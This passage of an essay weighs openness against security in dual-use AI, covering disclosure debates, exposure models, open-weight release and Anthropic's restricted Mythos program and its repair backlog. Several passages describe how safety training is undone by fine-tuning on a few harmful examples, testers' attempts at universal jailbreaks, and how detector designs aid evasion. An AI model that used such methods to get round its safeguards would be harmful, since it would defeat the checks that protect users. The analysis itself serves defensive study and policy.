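# Openness in dual-use AI: when it helps defenders and when it helps attackers

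## What can be opened, and why response time matters

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can find a mistake in a program's code that would let an outsider take over the computer, then write an attack that proves the mistake is real. The programmer who maintains the software can use that result to repair it, but a thief can use it to break in. Capabilities that serve both protection and attack are called dual-use. They are easiest to see in software, but they also exist in biology. Predicting how a genetic change affects the shell of a virus helps researchers who build gene therapies, and it could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave that example when it launched two new models in June 2026. It also said that queries that are useful from a security professional can be dangerous from a criminal.

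Whoever holds such a capability must decide how much of it to share. Openness, or transparency, means making a flaw, a method, a model's weights or the workings of a system available beyond its makers. Defenders can then look for weaknesses to fix, but attackers can look for the same weaknesses to exploit. Which side gains more is a question about the offense-defense balance, a term from the study of war for how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer conflict and nine that defenders do, and found no single answer to which side AI will favor. A particular case is easier to judge, and the answer depends on what was opened, who could act on it first, and how long protection took to reach the people at risk.

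A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone could use to cause harm, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. A patch removes the vulnerability, but it protects users only once they have installed it. An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on computers its developer controls, and people can use it only through the developer's service. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples, to change what it does. Safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring or account bans, are meant to stop a model from helping with harm.

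### Flaws, methods, weights and systems

Publishing a software flaw reveals it to every reader, though at first only those with the skill to write an exploit can do much with it. Schneier (2000), in the computer security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, described how the risk then grows. The announcement increases the number of people who know about the flaw, and the release of an automatic attack tool causes a far steeper increase in the number who can attack. Nobody can withdraw the announcement, but a patch can make it useless to attackers on each machine where the patch is installed, which is why security researchers have long argued about how much warning a software maker should get before publication.

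Publishing a research method has wider effects than publishing a single flaw, because readers can apply the method to targets its author never examined. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked who gains from such a publication. The attackers who gain most can use the method but could not have invented it. Experts gain little because they could have worked it out alone, and unskilled attackers cannot apply it. Authors can influence how many attackers benefit by choosing what to release. More people can use working code than a description of results, and still more can use an easy tool. Authors cannot withdraw a method once it is public, and defenders benefit only if a remedy exists and they can afford to deploy it widely. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to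 replace the whole master-key system, so knowledge of the attack spread much faster than protection against it.

Releasing a model's weights gives away the capability itself. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, sort the people who can make use of released weights by their resources:

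- ordinary users, who rely on published tricks and ready-made tools for getting round safeguards;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain all of it;
- organizations with expertise and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

Running and retraining the largest models takes serious equipment, which keeps most people from modifying them. But one well-equipped team can remove a model's safeguards and post the altered version for ordinary users to download. Removing the safeguards is not hard for such a team, because training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training.

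The developer also cannot take the weights back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts as a real barrier to casual misuse, but copies on private disks remain. The developer cannot see what people do with the model or make them install a corrected version. Defenders benefit from the same loss of control, because a hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines, adapt it to its software, keep its data private, and go on using it whatever the developer later decides.

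The last thing that can be opened is the system around the model, which is easy to confuse with the model itself. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, share one underlying model but have different systems around it. In Fable 5, the version for the general public, separate AI filters check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted the hacking filters in Mythos 5 and gave it to a small group of vetted defenders. A thief using Fable 5 and a defender using Mythos 5 could therefore query the same weights and get very different help. Anthropic keeps the traffic of both products for 30 days to look for abuse. It also suspended access to both and later restored it, which no developer could do with weights people had already downloaded.

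Opening such a system means telling outsiders how its filters and account checks work, what its monitoring flags, or which tools the model can use. This helps both independent testers and attackers find gaps. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the design of a detector can become a guide to avoiding it. The developer cannot erase what people have learned, but can make it outdated by changing the system for every user at once. It can also choose who examines the system. Anthropic paid outside testers to attack Fable 5's filters, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that defeats the safeguards in general. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress toward one in a short trial. With open weights, whoever runs the model decides which of these safeguards to keep.

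Hosting a model still doesn't guarantee control over it. Some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and Tse and colleagues point out that this can also override safeguards. A fair comparison is between an open release and the hosted product as it actually performs.

### Marginal risk

That comparison is the core of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. If a model only repeats what a library or a search engine offers, releasing it adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) give a procedure for assessing marginal risk. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk and the defenses that exist without open models, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond,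 and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

In February 2024, they also applied the procedure to automated searches for software flaws. They rated the added risk from open models as low, partly because they knew of no attacker who had used one successfully. That rating is now out of date because models can write working exploits, but the procedure still applies.

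Marginal risk works well for judging one release against the world as it stands, but poorly for judging a policy of releasing, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase. Shevlane and Dafoe had already objected to a similar argument, the researcher's defense that some other group will soon publish the same thing. They propose that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

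### Measuring exposure

The harm a release adds depends heavily on timing. Schneier called the period in which attackers can use a flaw the "window of exposure", and insisted that it stays open until users install the patch, however early the maker publishes it. In early 2000, thieves stole credit card numbers through a flaw in Microsoft's web server, although a patch had been available for a year and a half.

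A short calculation captures the idea. Let A be the time at which a working attack is ready, and let D(i) be the time at which target i gets its protection. The exposure of that target is

max(0, D(i) − A).

The formula uses zero for targets that are protected before the attack exists, because exposure can't be negative. Adding up the exposure of all targets gives a total in device-days. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for a single flaw, and divides the time attackers need by a factor that represents how much AI helps them.

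Suppose a maker publishes a flaw and its patch on day 0, and 1,000,000 devices need the patch. Owners install it on 900,000 devices on day 7 and on the other 100,000 on day 60.

| Attack ready | Exposure of the 900,000 | Exposure of the 100,000 | Total device-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 5.4 million | 5.9 million | 11.3 million |
| Day 14 | 0 | 4.6 million | 4.6 million |

The slow tenth of the devices accounts for more than half of the exposure if the attack comes on day 1, and for all of it if the attack comes on day 14. Each day's delay to the attack prevents one device-day of exposure for every device still unpatched, which is 1,000,000 device-days for a day in the first week and 100,000 for a day in the second. If the slow owners patched on day 30 instead of day 60, the total in both rows would fall by 3 million device-days.

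Real attacks now tend to resemble the upper row, or worse. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces data in which the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025–2026. The data cover only exploited flaws, take their dates from sources that define an exploit differently, and do not show that AI caused the fall. Part of the explanation is that a patch also discloses the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old and new programs to see what changed. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), this now takes hours, down from days or weeks. That speed makes the patch gap dangerous. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching the people it protects, and it matters for browsers such as Firefox. *The Oracle's Gambit* favors restricted access, giving defenders a new model before everybody else to win back time. In the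 formula, this head start lets defenders bring D(i) forward before the new model can bring A forward.

### Finding the flaw first

The formula assumes that an attack will occur. Openness also affects how often attacks occur, because it lets more people search for flaws. This makes a defender more likely to find a flaw and fix it everywhere before any attacker knows of it, in which case exposure is zero.

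Suppose that in the invented example the person who found the flaw tells nobody, so no patch appears, and that attackers who discovered it independently could use it against all 1,000,000 devices for 200 days before anyone noticed. That would be 200 million device-days of exposure. Publishing the flaw with a patch leads to 11.3 million, even if an attack is certain to follow on day 1. Silence is therefore better only if the chance of independent discovery is below about 6 percent, or below about 2 percent if publication would lead to an attack on day 14. Shevlane and Dafoe think independent discovery is likely for software flaws, which are plentiful and easier to find than scientific results. This is one of their reasons for thinking that disclosure often favors defense in software, though they do not assume the same for AI research.

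There is now some evidence that defenders with better tools find flaws before attackers exploit them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied 13 large American organizations that Anthropic gave early access to a model that finds software flaws. The probability that attackers were already exploiting one of their flaws when it became public fell by about 70 percent relative to Chinese firms without access. This supports the mechanism but not openness to everyone, since Anthropic chose the users and withheld the model from others. Mosk could see when makers fixed their flaws but not when customers installed the fixes, so the result covers only half of D(i).

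More discovery can even delay D(i). In Faghani's model of a repair queue, the backlog grows whenever usable reports arrive faster than staff can deal with them, and overloaded staff begin to leave urgent flaws waiting behind minor ones. Mosk found no such slowdown, but the organizations in that study include some of the world's richest software makers. A volunteer who maintains a free program at weekends is much closer to the position of Faghani's overloaded staff.

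### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that attackers always have a motive to exploit a flaw. Of the roughly 177,000 vulnerabilities in Mosk's data, all published since January 2024, attackers exploited only about 1 percent within two or three months, so most unpatched devices are exposed to attacks that nobody builds. But interest in a flaw can spread among attackers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the attackers on an unpatched flaw as a population that can multiply. If it does, day 50 is more dangerous than day 5, and counting device-days understates the risk from the slowest tenth of devices to be patched.

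Schneier argued that detection, by contrast, can close the window of exposure completely if an alarm catches intruders in the act, whatever flaw they used. Lohn lists detection among the defenders' advantages, noting that they can record what happens on their own networks and that an intruder usually has to get through several stages undetected.

The calculation also counts every device-day equally, whether the device is a toy or the server that runs an intensive care ward. In biology, the unit has to change because the target is a person. D(i) becomes the day a vaccine or treatment reaches that person, and each infection can expose others. Some viruses still have no vaccine, including HIV, despite decades of work.

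## Publishing software flaws: the older debate

Computer security researchers were arguing about openness long before anyone released a model's weights, and many concluded that it helps defenders. Part of that belief comes from cryptography, where designers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how a cipher works, so security has to rest on the key alone. Programmers who publish their source code, the human-readable text of a program, added that mistakes are soon fixed when many people can look for them. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, compared software with war. An army keeps the map of its minefields secret because it has little to learn about them from outsiders, whereas software flaws are hard to hide, and news of one prompts programmers to fix it.

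### Secrecy, full disclosure and deadlines

A researcher who finds a flaw can keep it secret, publish everything at once, or tell the software's maker first and publish later. Some favor secrecy because criminals can't use a flaw they don't know about, and users can do little to protect themselves until a patch exists. But secrecy also suits makers who don't want to admit a problem, and it can backfire. In 2003 Citibank obtained a court order against reporting on flaws in cash machine systems, which Anderson and two colleagues had described at a trial. Anderson (2005) writes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that the order pushed the three into publishing their attacks in the days before the hearing. Readers downloaded the report more than 110,000 times.

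Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw immediately, sometimes with exploit code, whether or not a patch exists. Users who hear of the flaw can at least take precautions, such as switching off the affected feature, and the software's maker comes under pressure to repair it. The drawback is that attackers can have the details before anyone has a patch.

Coordinated disclosure tries to keep the pressure on makers while shortening that period. The finder tells the maker privately and sets a deadline, commonly 90 days, for making the details public. Dark Reading's *Coordinated disclosure bug bounties help speed patches* describes an early version, which the security consultant Jeff Forristal drafted in 2000. It gave the maker time to fix a flaw, but let the finder publish alone if the maker stopped giving updates or took unreasonably long. Anderson thinks makers may do little without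 the threat of publication. One maker spent the whole notice period arguing about which department was to blame, and an older study of IBM's mainframe software found that the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them.

### Why openness might help both sides equally

Anderson is better known for proving in 2002 that, under ideal conditions, it makes no difference whether a system is open or closed. The proof starts from how slowly testing improves software. Testers find the obvious flaws first. After t random tests, with every discovered flaw repaired, the next test has roughly a K/t chance of exposing another, where K depends on the quality of the original code.

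Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. The testers have now done the equivalent of only t/λ tests, so they have left more flaws in the program. Someone with the source code would find the next one at a rate of K/(t/λ), or λK/t. But the attackers don't have the source code either, which divides their rate by λ:

(1/λ) × λK/t = K/t

Attackers find flaws in a closed system at the same rate as they would in an open one, because closing the code slows their search but leaves more flaws to find.

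The effects take time to cancel out, though. If a maker tests a program privately for years and then opens it, attackers start at the higher rate of λK/t and keep an advantage until the testers catch up. A new AI model that makes flaws easier to find would have the same effect on existing software if both sides got it on the same day.

The theorem also assumes that there are many independent flaws, that people search at random, and that makers fix each flaw as soon as somebody finds it. Anderson wanted to draw attention to how these conditions fail. Makers delay patches and customers delay installing them, so most network attacks at the time used flaws that already had a patch. Flaws can also be related. After researchers published the first attacks on the processors that protect bank PINs, in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

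Another reason large numbers of obscure flaws favor attackers is that an attacker needs only one. If a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average, an attacker will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, or 0.1% of the total, and will almost certainly have missed the one the attacker uses.

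### Rediscovery and the stock of flaws

If repairs barely reduce the stock of flaws, publishing one may do more harm than good. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, worked out when this would be so. A researcher who publishes a flaw with its patch exposes everyone who is slow to install it, at a cost of C(pub). A researcher who stays silent causes no harm unless a criminal finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, costing C(priv), and then the public phase follows anyway. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

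p × (C(priv) + C(pub)) > C(pub).

How high p must be depends heavily on how much damage secret attacks do. In the invented case of a million devices, with 200 days of unnoticed attacks, p has to exceed only about 6 percent. Rescorla expected secret attacks to do much less damage, because few criminals would share the secret and heavy use would give it away, perhaps within a month. If the secret phase does a tenth as much damage as the public one, p has to exceed 91 percent.

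To estimate p, Rescorla looked for signs that researchers were depleting the supply of flaws. If they were, discoveries in any given version of a program should become rarer as it ages. He used data from ICAT, a US government index of published flaws. In regressions on four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, he found no significant decline in discoveries. When he grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a significant decline.

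Pooling 1,391 flaws did produce a downward curve, but the curve exaggerates the decline because recent programs could not yet contain old flaws. Even on that curve, it takes about 34 months to find half the flaws, and the chance that someone rediscovers a given flaw within a year is about 22 percent. Rescorla then considered the case where every flaw is eventually found. Publishing a flaw now still brings the damage forward, and most people would rather suffer it later. If society discounts future harm by 3 percent a year, discovery by criminals has to be about 12 percent more damaging than publication to justify publishing, and this rises to about 52 percent if the discount rate is 12 percent.

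Rescorla concluded that the evidence could not show that routine publication was worth the effort. The analysis left out any pressure on makers to write better software, as well as research into new kinds of flaw. It also assumed that people find flaws in random order. On a mailing list in June 2004, a critic objected that finders tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla agreed that the extent of rediscovery was an open question. If the critic is right, the flaws researchers find are more likely than the average flaw to be found by someone else too. A later study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, supports Rescorla's low estimate of rediscovery, though Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, do not consider the study conclusive.

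Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both sides search harder. They count zero-days, flaws that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them while the defenders independently find D, the attacker can expect to hold

A × (N − D)/N zero-days.

If a piece of software has ten flaws and an attacker and a defender search with equal effort, the attacker will on average hold 1.6 zero-days when each side has found two flaws. That average rises to 2.5 when each has found five, falls back to 1.6 when each has found eight, and reaches zero when both have found all ten. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Rescorla's pessimism fits the early part of this curve.

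The model also gives a reason to restrict access. If only the defenders improve, from two discoveries to eight, the attacker's zero-days fall from 1.6 to 0.4 without first rising. Defenders also do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe thought more likely with highly optimized automated tools than with human searchers. But the model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. In practice, defenders reach the stage that favors them only if they find most of the flaws in their software faster than programmers add new ones. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has since claimed that flaws can be exhausted.

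### What happened after publication

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured how attackers respond to publication. They recorded traffic on 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Software checked the traffic for attempts to use 328 randomly chosen flaws and found attempts on 44. The researchers then compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on those still secret.

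By this comparison, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per machine per day, and releasing a patch for a known flaw removed 0.48. Publishing a secret flaw together with its patch added 0.25, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The first figure is less reliable than it appears, because nearly all of it comes from three of the eight comparisons between periods, the last of them in January 2003. In a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws, publication added only 0.11 attacks a day. Attacks also rose after a patch for a known flaw in that regression, but fell in a further one that accounted for the passage of time. Publication raised attacks in each of these analyses, but the effect of patches depends on the method.

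The study's honeypots counted attempted attacks, so the data don't show how many real users had protected themselves in time. Every "secret" flaw in the sample also became public later, because the researchers drew the sample from a database of published flaws. The data therefore don't cover flaws that their finders never report, which was the case Rescorla worried about. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication if a patch came with the announcement and 40 days after if none did, probably because attackers learn from the patch.

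A later paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that attacks spread faster and reach more targets after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. A course summary from Temple University adds that the total volume of attacks stays the same, but the attacks come earlier in a flaw's life, when fewer machines have the patch.

The benefit to weigh against this is faster repair, which *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) examines. An earlier analysis by the same team used records from the SecurityFocus database and from CERT, an American center that coordinated reports of flaws. The team concluded that early disclosure leads software makers to release patches sooner, and that makers responded faster when CERT published the flaw. Makers have a financial reason to respond, since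 other research found that their market value falls when someone discloses a flaw in their products. Arora, Telang and a third colleague also argued from theory that neither secrecy nor instant publication is best, and that a well-chosen deadline makes companies patch in good time.

Publishing working exploits seems to add little useful pressure on companies. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on a study by the security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute of 473 exploited flaws. Exploit code released before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies treat the problem as urgent. Taken together, these results favor coordinated disclosure over full disclosure. They are much weaker evidence that publication is better than silence, because none of them measures how many break-ins publication prevented.

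### From software flaws to AI research

In 2019 AI researchers adopted the vocabulary of this debate. OpenAI withheld the largest versions of its text generator GPT-2 and called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for telling the maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics also cited security practice. One of two students who rebuilt the model pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI had waited several months. Shevlane and Dafoe replied to both sides that software flaws are an unusually favorable case for openness, and that AI researchers could not assume the same of their own work.

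Their framework compares what publication adds for attackers with what it adds for defenders. Attackers again gain most when they can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves or got it from other attackers. The same conditions apply to defenders, but they also need people to work on a remedy, a remedy that works, and a way to get it to everyone at risk. Some knowledge is also inherently more useful to one side. Centrifuge plans, for example, help a country enrich uranium for a bomb but don't help its neighbor build a better bunker.

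Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The factors look very different there than for a routine software flaw:

| Factor | Routine software flaw | Imitating a voice |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, since flaws are plentiful | Many could copy published work, but few could invent the method |
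| Can attackers use it? | Easily, once someone releases exploit code | Easily, once someone releases a trained model |
| Does publication warn defenders? | Yes, of a flaw they had missed | Only a little, because the misuse is obvious |
| Is there a remedy? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Partly, through detection or other identity checks |
| Can the remedy spread? | Yes, often by automatic update | Slowly, because people have to change their habits |

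The weakness in the second case is people's trust in familiar voices, which is useful to them nearly all the time. Even a detector that attackers couldn't evade would have to monitor telephone calls, and it would interrupt some honest ones. Shevlane and Dafoe also object to dismissing the risk on the grounds that a hostile state could do the research itself. Most attackers are less capable than a state, and publication helps them more. Some defenders are large technology companies that might well have made the discovery on their own, so they gain less from reading about it.

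They tentatively concluded that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. This judgment covered only deliberate misuse, and they accepted that the benefits for science, the economy and public oversight could still justify publishing.

Such a judgment can be checked only in part. The spread of a patch is fairly easy to measure by counting the machines that have installed it. The delay before the first attack gives a rough idea of how quickly attackers learn from a publication. Rediscovery is much harder to observe, because criminals don't announce what they find. Nobody can measure in advance whether a good remedy will turn up. The framework also gives no weights, so two people could agree about every row of the table and still disagree about whether to publish.

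The choice of baseline matters here, as it does for marginal risk. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging the whole line of research a paper belongs to, because later work can remove its limitations. Some people had dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but other researchers soon built models that were easier to steer.

The contrast between software and AI is also less sharp when an AI model attacks software. Shevlane and Dafoe based much of their pessimism on the difficulty of changing social habits, and regarded digital systems as the easiest to repair on a large scale. By that reasoning, a model that finds flaws in web browsers is closer to the favorable case, because programmers can patch the flaws it finds. But each patch removes one flaw and leaves the model able to look for the next, so releasing it commits the software's maintainers to a long series of repairs.

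## Claude Mythos Preview: giving defenders access first

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model, the forerunner of Mythos 5, could find flaws in software and write exploits for them without human guidance. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes these findings and the program of the same name, which gave selected defenders access to the model.

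### Who got the model

Eleven partners joined Anthropic at the launch on April 7, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They all used it as a hosted model. They could scan their own code and open-source code, and test their systems by attacking them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source organizations. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

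Most other defenders had to wait for access. The first group included few organizations in power, water or healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, from more than 15 countries, including some in those industries. Each had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By that standard, a hospital may not qualify even if the company that makes its software does. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

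Anthropic loosened the terms over time. By late May, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, partners could share their findings more widely, including with regulators and open-source maintainers. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the newer model would also power Claude Security, a scanning product. SecurityWeek reports that customers submit code they own and get back a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but never use the model directly. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security teams that apply and qualify.

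Defenders who rely on a hosted model can also lose access to it. The US government, citing security worries, forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June and relaxed its order weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Anthropic restricted the model because no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, and it expected competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Defenders could use that time to fix flaws. In IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026), Ed Skoudis, president of the security college SANS Technology Institute, hoped that attackers with a later model would then find nothing left to exploit. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a head start works only if the chosen defenders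 deploy their protection before attackers get a substitute and before any public release.

Collecting so many unpatched flaws creates a new risk. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, told IT Brew that both states and criminals would want to steal them. Secrecy also makes Anthropic's claims hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and said Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, though that is a different skill from finding flaws.

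Anthropic partly addresses the secrecy problem by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code computed from its full description. When the description comes out later, anyone can check that it matches the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had recorded the finding when it published the hash, but not that the flaw is serious.

### What the search found

By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to the program's first progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity.

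Outsiders can't check the partners' total, but they have examined part of a separate search that Anthropic ran on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and concluded that 91 percent were real flaws but only 62 percent deserved the rating. If the same 62 percent applied to the partners' total, about 6,000 serious flaws would remain.

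The software's own maintainers have rated the flaws more strictly. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings of flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. One flaw that deserved its rating was in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to check that it has reached a bank's real website.

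Mozilla has given the fullest account of how flaws found by AI models get fixed. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to fixes for 22 flaws in Firefox 148. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that 180 of these were of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Mozilla relied on software and engineers as well as the model. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes Mozilla's software, which assigns the model a file to search and lets it write and run tests to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Mozilla then removes duplicates, and engineers fix the remaining bugs. In April 2026 they fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

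Many of the flaws Mozilla has described allow an escape from the sandbox, the isolated process in which Firefox runs a website. To use one, an attacker would first need another flaw to take over that process. The logs also contained many attempts at one kind of escape that failed because Mozilla had already redesigned that part of the browser. A redesign like this blocks a whole family of attacks, including ones nobody has found yet.

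Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that these results could end attackers' long-standing advantage. Automated tests used to miss flaws that a skilled person could find by reading the code. An attacker could spend months of expert work looking for one such flaw, but a defender would have had to do the same work across the whole program. If a machine can find every flaw a person can, those months of work no longer give the attacker an advantage. Mozilla has found no kind of flaw that people can discover and Mythos Preview cannot, and the model has found none that an elite researcher could not have found. Mozilla concludes that the defects are finite and that defenders can find them all.

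If so, Firefox would reach the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where attackers have no zero-days left. We can't tell from the published numbers how close it is. A better model and better tools found 271 flaws in a browser that Opus 4.6 had recently searched, so a search can look complete because the model and tools have reached their limits. A stronger sign that few flaws remain would be increasingly capable models finding fewer of them in the same code.

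Mozilla thinks defenders can find every flaw because people designed Firefox in parts that they can understand. But it worries that as AI writes more of the code, programs may outgrow human understanding, and their bugs may become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. Mozilla also warns other teams that they may have to put all their other work aside, since fixing each bug properly takes human attention.

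### The backlog of repairs

Open-source projects had more trouble keeping up. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. The number was low partly because most of the usual 90 days before public disclosure remained. But maintainers were already struggling with many poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

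Companies moved much faster on their own software. In three weeks, Claude Security customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model. Anthropic attributed this largely to customers repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Microsoft said its number of new patches would keep growing for some time, and Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release.

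In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported a less favorable count that Garrity made for the security company VulnCheck. Using Anthropic's public ledger of findings in open-source software, Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4 percent of the total had a fix. Anthropic had not replied to the magazine's request for comment before publication.

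The ledger probably understates the repairs. On a dashboard with the same date as the ledger, Anthropic (2026) gives a much higher number of patches:

| Count | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard, May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Dashboard, November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Ledger, November 2 | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Some maintainers release a fix without publishing a notice, and Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in CVE, the standard public catalog, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. It also found that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629, so repairs had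 not stalled. But they were falling behind, and even by the dashboard's count, the number of reports without a patch tripled from about 1,500 in May to about 4,500 in November.

Some of those reports need no patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess. In October Anthropic launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. VulnCheck objects that this gives more of the work to the people Glasswing promised to help. The dashboard's figures can also overstate the program's success, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a fix exists, whether or not users have installed it.

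The ledger offers a little evidence about rediscovery, which Rescorla could only estimate. In September, Garrity found 18 published flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Entries marked as duplicates are weaker evidence, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings. The number of duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, and VulnCheck suggested that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while they were pending.

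Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws VulnCheck counted, which the company sees as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Attackers exploit about 1 percent of flaws in general, which would be four or five of these 442. The difference is too small to support a conclusion about the danger or about whether the head start had worked.

### The cost of a fix

Pesoli and colleagues explain why cheaper discovery leads to fewer repairs than one might expect. They divide the cost of a campaign into five parts:

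C(total) = C(G) + C(V) + C(I) + C(R) + C(T)

- C(G) is the cost of generating reports of possible flaws.
- C(V) is the cost of checking the reports and removing duplicates.
- C(I) is the cost of proving that a flaw could do harm, where maintainers need this to set priorities.
- C(R) is the cost of preparing a remedy, including a patch and tests.
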